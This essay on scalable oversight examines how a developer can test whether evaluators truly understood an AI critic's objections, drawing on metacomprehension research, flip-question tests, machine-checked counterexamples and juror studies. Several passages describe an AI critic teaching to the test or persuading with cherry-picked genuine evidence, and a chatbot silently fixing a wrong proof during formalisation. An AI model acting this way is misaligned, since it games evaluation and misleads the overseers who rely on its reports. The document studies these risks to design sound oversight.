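Psychologists use the term "metacomprehension accuracy" for how well people's ratings of their own understanding match their test results. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, predict how well they will answer questions about each one, and then answer them. The researchers then calculate the correlation between predictions and scores for each person. A correlation of 1 means that the person knew exactly which texts they had understood best, while 0 means that their predictions were unrelated to their scores.

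A common measure is gamma. Suppose the official at the research funder reads six critiques, predicts her score on each and takes the tests. A researcher looks at every pair of critiques for which both her predictions and her scores differ. C is the number of pairs in which she scored higher where she had expected to, and D is the number in which she scored lower:

γ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

If γ is 0.25, she has put 62.5% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

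People are usually poor at judging how well they have understood a text. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020) combined 94 studies in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26) between learners' judgments of their comprehension and their test performance. In a later meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring what they have learned.

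An evaluator who reads critiques of grant analyses all day may do even worse, because those critiques cover related topics, while most of these studies used texts on unrelated ones. *Conceptual overlap among texts impedes comprehension monitoring* (2023) found in two experiments that people judged their understanding less accurately when the texts shared more concepts. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (Wiley, George and Griffin, 2025) reports that the correlation approaches zero when all the texts come from one textbook.

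These correlations measure whether people can tell which material they understood better. People can also overrate their understanding overall. The 188 students in Wiley and colleagues' experiment expected to answer about 51% of the questions correctly but answered 38%. Choosing clever evaluators would not solve the problem. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis covering 2,406 people, found that better learners were slightly worse at judging which material they had learned, partly because they underrated themselves.

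Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related mistake in 2002, the "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write down, step by step, how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying. The official may likewise think she understands selection effects because she remembers the funder's story, and discover that she doesn't when she tries to explain why the funding rule creates a gap.

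### What makes these judgements more accurate

People judge their understanding more accurately if they first have to use it. In a study of adults that Engelen and colleagues describe, writing a few keywords for each text some time after reading raised the correlation between judged and actual understanding from 0.27 to 0.70. Writing delayed summaries raised it from 0.28 to 0.60 in one experiment and from 0.21 to 0.64 in another. The usual explanation is that people who have just read a text still remember its wording and mistake this for understanding. Once they forget the wording, they have to rely on what they understood of the argument.

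The psychologist Keith Thiede took part in all three studies, and other results are less impressive. Engelen and colleagues found no benefit from keywords or summaries among Dutch schoolchildren. In *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Chinese university students judged their understanding less accurately after a delay than without one. Across studies of these and similar techniques, the average correlation is about 0.14 without them and 0.41 with them, so they seem to help, but much less than the early figures suggest.

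Sketching has a smaller effect. Half of the students in Wiley and colleagues' experiment drew the process that each text described, such as how caves form. The results imply that sketching raised the average correlation from about 0.11 to 0.27, but it did not noticeably reduce students' overconfidence. The students who judged themselves most accurately tended to say that they had considered whether they could explain or connect the ideas, while others had relied on how familiar or interesting the topic was.

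Explaining a text may help people judge their understanding of it more than preparing to explain it does. Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter (2021), in *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, describe an experiment by Fukaya in which students who explained texts judged their understanding 0.91 SD more accurately than those who only expected to explain them or who wrote keywords. However, Wiley and colleagues cite a later study of psychology texts in which explaining produced small and sometimes non-significant improvements.

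Asking people to rate their understanding does not directly improve it. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, Hausman and Kubik (2023) found in an experiment with 210 people that those who rated their understanding after a delay did no better on a later test than those who did not.

Even a correlation of 0.70 would be of limited use to a developer. She could tell which of six critiques an evaluator had understood best, but the evaluator might have understood none of them well enough to give a reliable verdict.

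### Confidence after videos and chatbots

A developer mainly needs to compare evaluators with one another. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) compared trainee primary school teachers who had watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. The trainees then rated statements such as "I understood, what energy means in physics" on a five-point scale. Among those who only watched the video, the correlation between these ratings and test scores was 0.21, so the ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores.

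Before taking the test, other trainees had to apply the video's ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill. Their average rating fell from 3.60 to 3.30, but they scored no better on the test than trainees who had only watched. Both groups got about half of the questions right, so the lower rating was probably more realistic. The correlation in this group was 0.36, but the difference from 0.21 could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, trainees who repeated what the video had said lowered their ratings less than those who applied it to new cases. So an evaluator who only restates a critique may remain too confident.

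Chatbots can also leave people overconfident. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 students and recent graduates one of four chatbots to help them learn a concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One was an ordinary chatbot that gave full answers. Of the other three, one asked users to explain the idea back, one presented competing arguments and one gave hints.

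After learning the concept, people with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but their average mark was 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. People who explained the idea back gave the lowest ratings (4.32) and got the highest marks (2.36). These differences in marks could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The results were clearer on the puzzle, where the ordinary chatbot's users averaged 1.40 out of 4 and those who received hints did best. The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers and had no quizzes or summaries, so the experiment does not show which of these differences affected the scores.

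Researchers still use people's own ratings to evaluate AI explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a study in which 128 people saw charts of how AI systems reach decisions, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. Participants may have learned something, but the study did not test them on it. Fluent but wrong explanations might have raised their ratings just as much.

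### A question she cannot answer by copying

A developer would learn little from the official's verdict on the report, because she can copy the critic's. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a "flip question", which asks what would have to be different for the correct verdict to change.

In Trattner's example, someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who do not exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, so the right response is to withhold judgement. The flip question lists four changes to how researchers obtained the evidence, leaving the findings as they are, and asks which one would alter that response:

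- They ran the trial in adults who do not exercise regularly.
- They ran it in younger trained athletes.
- It lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- They measured performance by cycling instead of running.

Only the first change matters. Someone told that the evidence is insufficient still has to work out why. The option about younger athletes identifies people who know that the choice of participants matters but don't know how.

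For the funder's report, the question could be which of these changes would make the critic's objection wrong:

- The funder held a lottery.
- A computer program applied the funding rule, instead of a committee.
- The report covered 3,000 funded projects instead of 300.
- All of the projects were in biology.

The lottery is the right answer. But if the critic's lesson already mentioned lotteries, the official can copy this answer too, so the test needs changes that the lesson did not cover.

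Trattner's theory also predicts that people learn from flip questions. It holds that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and that they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. People who trust an assistant completely have little reason to check, so an assistant that is always right could leave them less able to judge alone. A flip question forces them to check however much they trust the assistant. So far, only simulations support the theory, and they show what follows from its assumptions, not how people learn. But a developer can use flip questions as a test even if the theory is wrong, as long as evaluators cannot copy the answers.

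### A test for the official

A flip question directs the official's attention to the features that might matter. Trattner distinguishes using a rule when told that it applies from recognising, unprompted, that a new case calls for it. An evaluator needs to do both, so the test should also include new cases presented in full. In each case below, the critic objects in much the same way that the report leaves something out, and the objection is right only half the time.

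| Report | Is the objection right? | Mistake the case can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital admits anyone with disease A or disease B. A report on its patients concludes that A protects people against B. | Yes | Thinking that the idea applies only to funders |
| A computer program accepts every proposal that is novel or rigorous. A report on the funded projects concludes that novelty harms rigour. | Yes | Blaming the gap on biased staff |
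| A journal adds a score for newsworthiness to a score for care, and publishes the papers with the highest totals. A report on published papers concludes that newsworthy research is less careful. | Yes | Looking for the word "or" |
| A funder holds a lottery. A report on the funded projects concludes that novel proposals are less often rigorous. | No | Objecting whenever rejected proposals are missing |
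| A funder pays for any proposal that is novel or rigorous. A report on the funded projects advises it to audit the novel ones. | No | Forgetting what the report is for |
| A report covers every proposal from a funder's spring rounds, which attract the same mix as the autumn rounds. It concludes that novelty and rigour are unrelated. | No | Objecting whenever anything is missing |

The three false objections are as important as the true ones, because with both included, someone who accepts or rejects every objection gets only three cases right. Trattner likewise recommends including claims whose evidence is barely sufficient, to catch people who have learned a rule too broadly.

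The official should also explain the flaw back. If she explains only the original report, she can repeat the critic's words, so it would be better to ask her why the objection fails in the case about audits. She also has to give a verdict, since she could explain an idea without acting on it, like Malfatti's science teacher.

Waiting an hour or two before the test would probably make it more informative, because the evaluator would have forgotten the critic's exact words and would have to rely on what she understood.

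### How much a pass should count

Suppose that 30% of evaluators understood the critique. Each takes a test of six cases, and gets a case right only by giving the correct verdict and naming the fact that decides it. Those who understood do this with a probability of 0.9 and the others with a probability of 0.4. The pass mark is five out of six. If the answers are independent, the chances of passing are:

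- **Understood:** 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.886
- **Did not understand:** 6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 + 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.041

Out of 1,000 evaluators, about 266 of the 300 who understood pass, along with 29 of the 700 who did not understand. The chance that someone who passes has understood is therefore 266 ÷ 295, or about 90%.

Asking evaluators "Did you understand?" would be much less informative. If 90% of those who understood said yes, and so did 70% of those who didn't, a yes would raise the chance that an evaluator had understood from 30% to only 36%.

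The 90% figure depends heavily on how well people can do without understanding. The table keeps everything else the same:

| Chance of getting a case right without understanding | Share of those people who pass | Chance that someone who passes has understood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 37% |

The chance that an evaluator who passes has understood the lesson also depends on how many evaluators understood it. If a flaw is so deep that only 5% did, a pass raises the chance from 5% to 53%. The developer could require six out of six, which would raise it to 87% but would also reject almost half of the evaluators who understood.

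The calculation assumes that answers are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose an official believes that a report on projects selected for their quality is always misleading. She could consistently get every case right except the one about audits. The calculation gives someone without understanding a 4% chance of passing, but she would be almost certain to pass, and would then wrongly reject every report on which projects to audit. A better test would have several cases for each likely mistake, and a pass mark for each group of cases instead of only a total.

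### When only the critic knows the subject

Any statistician could write and mark the official's test. But if a flaw depends on ideas that only the critic has, the critic may be the only one able to do either. Even an honest critic would then pass people who had learned its mistakes. Suppose the critic's idea has a 20% chance of being wrong, and evaluators learn wrong ideas as easily as right ones. If an evaluator who passes has a 90% chance of having learned the idea, the chance that they have learned a correct idea is only 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

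A critic could also teach to the test, even without intending to. If its training rewards it when evaluators pass, its lessons may come to include hints for spotting the right answers, such as that objections about lotteries are always wrong. Evaluators would get more cases right without understanding any better, and a pass would give the developer weaker and weaker evidence of understanding, as in the lower rows of the table.

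It would help to keep the test hidden from the critic, by having someone else write the cases and having the critic finish its lesson before seeing them. The developer would also have to replace the cases regularly, since a critic in training could learn what they have in common from the pattern of passes and failures. This works when people who know the subject can write the cases, and a few experts could write one test for hundreds of evaluators. But if experts understand the flaw well enough to write the cases, the developer could ask them for the verdict and use taught evaluators only when there are too many reports for the experts to judge.

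A second AI system could write and mark the test without seeing the critic's lesson. It might catch a careless or one-sided critic, and disagreement between the two systems would show the developer that one of them was wrong. Their agreement would be weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. If nobody independently checks either system's answers, the developer has to trust two systems instead of one.

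The developer could also test the critic's teaching on subjects that people already know. Experts would write tests on selection effects, contract law and surgery, and the developer would measure how often the critic's students passed. A critic whose students usually failed would be a poor choice for teaching anything harder. But good results would not guarantee that the critic could teach ideas that nobody has yet. The critic might be right less often about those ideas, or have no familiar words for them. Verification Learning Theory has the same limit, since it assumes that someone other than the assistant gives learners correct feedback after each claim.

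In some subjects, an evaluator's understanding can be tested against outcomes, such as wins and losses in chess. The official could predict what a set of funded projects will look like under a new funding rule. She could then check her prediction without the critic by running a simple program that creates 10,000 imaginary proposals, applies the rule and counts the results. She would still have to know that the program works the same way as the real funder, and for a flaw in an unfamiliar field, the critic might be the only one who could tell her.

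## Checkable evidence in place of understanding

An official who runs 10,000 imaginary proposals through a program can see whether a funding rule creates a gap, even if she can't explain why. A critic could work this way from the start, giving the evaluator checkable evidence instead of teaching her the ideas behind a flaw. Checkable evidence is something she can test directly, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a machine-checked proof. She would need to know only enough to run the test and see that the result settles whether the flaw is real.

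Checking the evidence can still require a lot of knowledge. In 2026, AI systems produced three famous counterexamples in mathematics, and the people who checked them needed very different knowledge.

### Three counterexamples

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's partial derivatives, is non-zero wherever the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives a map that breaks this rule, found with the AI model Claude Fable. With u = 1 + xy, it turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

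- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A checker first works out the determinant. All the terms containing x, y or z cancel, leaving −2. (Where x = 0, for example, it reduces to 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2.) The checker then puts in the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), for which u and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also give (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points. A student who has taken a first course in multivariable calculus can check all of this without knowing where the map came from. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

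The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number could not grow much faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with explicit numbers, in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Its formulas imply that the number of points has more than a quintillion digits, so nobody can check the result by drawing the points and counting pairs.

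Checkers therefore have to follow an argument in algebraic number theory. Computational Complexity's *OpenAI Produces a Counterexample to the Erdős Conjecture* (2026) names Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney as having verified it. They also asked Daniel Litt to check it, because he knew the theory it uses, and he was soon convinced. OpenAI announced that a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper. But not all nine of the paper's authors had checked the proof in detail. One of them, the Fields medallist W. T. Gowers, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to do so.

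Operators are like matrices but can act on spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, maps some closed part of the space, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that two specialists announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew their paper.

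In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that gives a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. It also posted a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the proof and running it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. The auditors also removed an axiom that the proof needs, and the one checker they tested this way rejected the result. People can run such checkers without understanding the proof.

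| Counterexample | What people check | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | A determinant and three substitutions | Multivariable calculus |
| Unit distance | A written argument | Specialist number theory |
| Invariant subspace | A checker's output and the formal statement | How to run the checker and what the statement means |

The unit distance result is a counterexample, but for most people it is no easier to check than any other proof. So a developer can't assume that a critic's evidence is checkable just because the critic labels it a counterexample.

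### Answers without explanations

Checking the Jacobian map does not show why it works. Its determinant could have had 1,329 nonconstant terms, and all of them vanish, although the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients between them. (Tao's post gives 1,299 terms, but the formula beside that number gives 1,329.) Mathematicians later partly explained the map by relating it to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three such factorizations, which is why three inputs give the same output. But Tao still has no fully satisfactory explanation for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

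The unit distance proof gives experts more to learn from, though Thomas Bloom, one of the nine authors, expects some to be disappointed that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. For the invariant subspace problem, a successful Lean run provides no explanation. People who want one can read Claude's paper or a walkthrough by the mathematician Cătălin Badea.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists object to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm the field. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points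 out that what counts as understanding has changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

An evaluator has a narrower job than a mathematician. If she only has to decide whether the Jacobian conjecture is true, two short calculations are enough. But those calculations won't help her judge the next conjecture, so she will need new evidence each time.

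### Showing the evidence and leaving out the verdict

Few claims that evaluators face are mathematical. Jain and colleagues tested evidence on everyday factual claims, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

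The researchers wanted people to handle the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these. In the main experiment, ten groups of about 72 people rated such sentences. One group had no help and was right 69.3% of the time. The others saw different parts of the AI's output. The group that saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, was right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023), the only significant improvement over working alone.

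The results differed more when the researchers separated the sentences the AI had judged correctly from the others. On sentences the AI got right, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it got wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. (The two figures for people without help average about 67%, not 69.3%, so one of them may be slightly off.)

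People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Seeing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed people. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, so much of the benefit probably came from the AI finding the right passage.

The evidence also improved the combined system, in which the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people decided the rest. The share of correct final verdicts rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the voters had the evidence.

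But in a later round, the same pool of people had become better at fact-checking, and the evidence no longer helped them (p = 0.647). Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The flaws were also mostly shallow, because anyone who can read a quotation can usually tell whether it supports a sentence. The study is good evidence that a critic should be careful about showing its verdict, but it doesn't show that quotations would help with a claim the evaluator can't understand.

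Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a general account of such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps people decide when to rely on an AI system only if it lets them verify the answer. It isn't enough for the explanation to be clear or to describe the system's reasoning accurately. For example, an AI system that says which exit a maze leads to can draw the route, and people can check the answer by tracing it. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, such explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were hard.

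Their account could also explain why AI explanations helped with law-school questions but not with predictions about students' results. But Fok and Weld think most decisions cannot be easily verified, however good the explanation is. If they are right, better explanations alone will not be enough for evaluators to confirm many deep flaws.

### Teaching jurors or asking them to defer

Courts faced a similar choice long before AI. In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller favour having expert witnesses educate jurors over having jurors defer to them. Jurors are supposed to reach a verdict by weighing evidence they understand, and if they just adopt an expert's conclusion, the expert has decided that part of the case.

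In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that trusting someone who has good reasons can be more rational than relying on one's own uninformed judgement. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing something always meant having all the evidence oneself, perhaps nobody would know what the experiment found. The argument is convincing for physicists, who know their colleagues' training and can lose their own reputations by trusting the wrong people, but less so for an AI critic, because people would have to know that it is competent and honest about flaws they can't check.

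Jurors seem to rely more on an expert's credentials when they don't understand the testimony. In 1996, Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel found that impressive credentials made mock jurors more likely to agree with an expert when the testimony was complex, but not when it was simple. People also miss some flaws in research. In a 2009 experiment by Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez, 248 people read an expert witness's account of a study. They rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when another factor changed along with the one being tested.

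Attempts to teach jurors have had mixed results. In 1989, Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Hedy Dexter found that a psychologist's testimony made mock jurors more sensitive to the conditions in which an eyewitness had seen a crime. But in a 2015 study by Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson, instructions made jurors more sceptical without making them more discerning. The researchers showed 335 people a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak eyewitness identification. Some then heard New Jersey's new jury instructions, which explain why such identifications can be unreliable. The odds of a guilty verdict were about 2.5 times as high with standard instructions as with the new ones, but the new instructions reduced trust in strong and weak identifications equally.

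A court can also ask for evidence about the expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that a layperson who can't predict an eclipse can still look at the sky and see whether the astronomer was right. A developer could similarly record how often a critic's claims prove correct, though the record would cover only flaws that people can check.

### What the evaluator still has to understand

When the official counts all 400 proposals, she is right to reject the report claiming that novelty harms rigour. But if the critic uses the same records to challenge the report advising which funded projects to audit, the gap disappears again, and she may reject that report too, even though its advice is sound. Her count is correct but irrelevant to choosing which projects to audit.

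With a machine-checked proof, the evaluator needs to know that the formal statement means what it is supposed to. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement of the invariant subspace result matches the one in the paper.

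Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that some operators on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, have no closed invariant subspace. If the Lean statement had been about Banach spaces instead of Hilbert spaces, a checker would have accepted a proof of this known result. To rule this out, Go Check Yourself unpacked every definition and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. The auditors also deleted the condition that the subspaces are closed, which makes the claim false, and confirmed that the proof no longer worked. A person has to know why "Hilbert" and "closed" matter to think of these tests.

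Some statements are much easier to check than others. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. It also reports that a tool confirmed this line matched the statement in Lean's standard library. A schoolchild can understand the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, even though the proof is far beyond almost everyone.

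Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, describes a harder case. Traytel asked Claude to write a machine-checked proof of a theorem about beating the stock market, which a second cousin had recently proved with two colleagues. Three weeks and more than 100,000 lines later, the proof was finished. Traytel admits to being "quite clueless about financial mathematics", and the theorem's statement is itself complicated. Someone in that position can confirm that the computer has accepted a proof, but may not be able to tell whether it proves the right theorem. (The obvious solution is to ask the cousin.)

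Even when the statement is right, the check may not answer the critic's objection, because the checked proof may differ from the one the critic read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the false equation x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also found milder mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written version needs four extra derivatives, while its closest counterpart in Lean needs five.

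So a Lean check can show that a theorem is true, but not that the written proof is sound. If a critic objects to the false equation, a successful Lean run does not rebut the objection. Setting x = 0 gives simpler evidence for the objection, because the left side is then 1 and the right side is −1.

### Evidence the critic has chosen

A critic could also mislead the evaluator with genuine evidence. To persuade the official that novelty harms rigour, it could show her ten novel proposals that lack rigour and ten other proposals that are rigorous. She could check all 20 against the funder's files and find every record accurate. But half of all novel proposals are rigorous, so if she had drawn ten of those at random, the chance that none was rigorous would be less than one in a thousand.

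How the critic selected its evidence matters less for some claims than for others. If an AI system claims that a program always works, one failing input refutes the claim, even if the critic tried a million inputs to find it. Likewise, the Jacobian map refutes the conjecture no matter how anyone found it. But if the claim is that the program usually works, or that novel projects are less rigorous on average, a few examples chosen by the critic show almost nothing. To see why, the official has to understand that selection can create a pattern, but the evidence was supposed to let her judge the claim without learning that idea.

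Jain and colleagues used a partial safeguard against this problem. A program guaranteed that the quotations came from the web pages, and the researchers warned people that the evidence could still be misleading or irrelevant. But the AI chose which quotations to show. The safeguard would be stronger if the evaluator, or a program the critic doesn't control, chose what to examine.

### Teaching only the link

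A critic could combine the two approaches by providing evidence and teaching only how it bears on the claim. Before the official looks at any records, the critic could tell her:

> The report says that novelty harms rigour in research generally. If so, novel proposals should be rigorous less often among all the proposals the funder received, including those it rejected. The report is wrong if you find no such difference, and my objection is wrong if you find the same difference as in the report.

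She then draws 50 novel proposals and 50 others at random from the files. The gap in the report was 50 percentage points. If novelty and rigour are unrelated, the gap in her sample will be less than about 20 points in either direction 95% of the time, so she is very unlikely to confuse a 50-point gap with no gap. But she should know before giving a verdict that a sample this small would not rule out a much smaller real gap.

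To learn this link, she needs to know which proposals the claim covers and why the sample has to be random, but not how the funding rule created the gap. The critic should also show her a case, such as the lottery, where the same count proves an objection wrong. The developer can test whether she knows which results would reverse her verdict. She should also practise on the report about audits, because she would otherwise apply the link wrongly there.

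This could save a lot of time when a flaw depends on many ideas the evaluator lacks. Under the same rough assumptions that gave 24 hours of practice for ten new ideas, learning only two would take about three hours. A specialist could also vet the link once for many evaluators. A statistician could approve the critic's instructions for every report that draws general conclusions from funded projects, and officials could do the counting. For a machine-checked proof, a mathematician could confirm what the formal statement means, and anyone could run the checker. The developer would still depend on the specialist, but only for a few sentences that other specialists could also read.

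This works only if there is evidence to link to. No calculation will show that a five-year research plan studies the wrong question, or that its results will be correct but useless. A critic could list similar projects that failed, but people can disagree about which projects are similar, and the critic could choose the ones that support its case. A funder could ask for a small pilot study and have the critic and the plan's author each predict the result. That would test the parts of the plan that can fail within a few months. Whether the question is worth five years of work depends partly on what the funder values and partly on what happens after the pilot ends. The funder would have to judge that without a test, and might need to learn a good deal about the field first.
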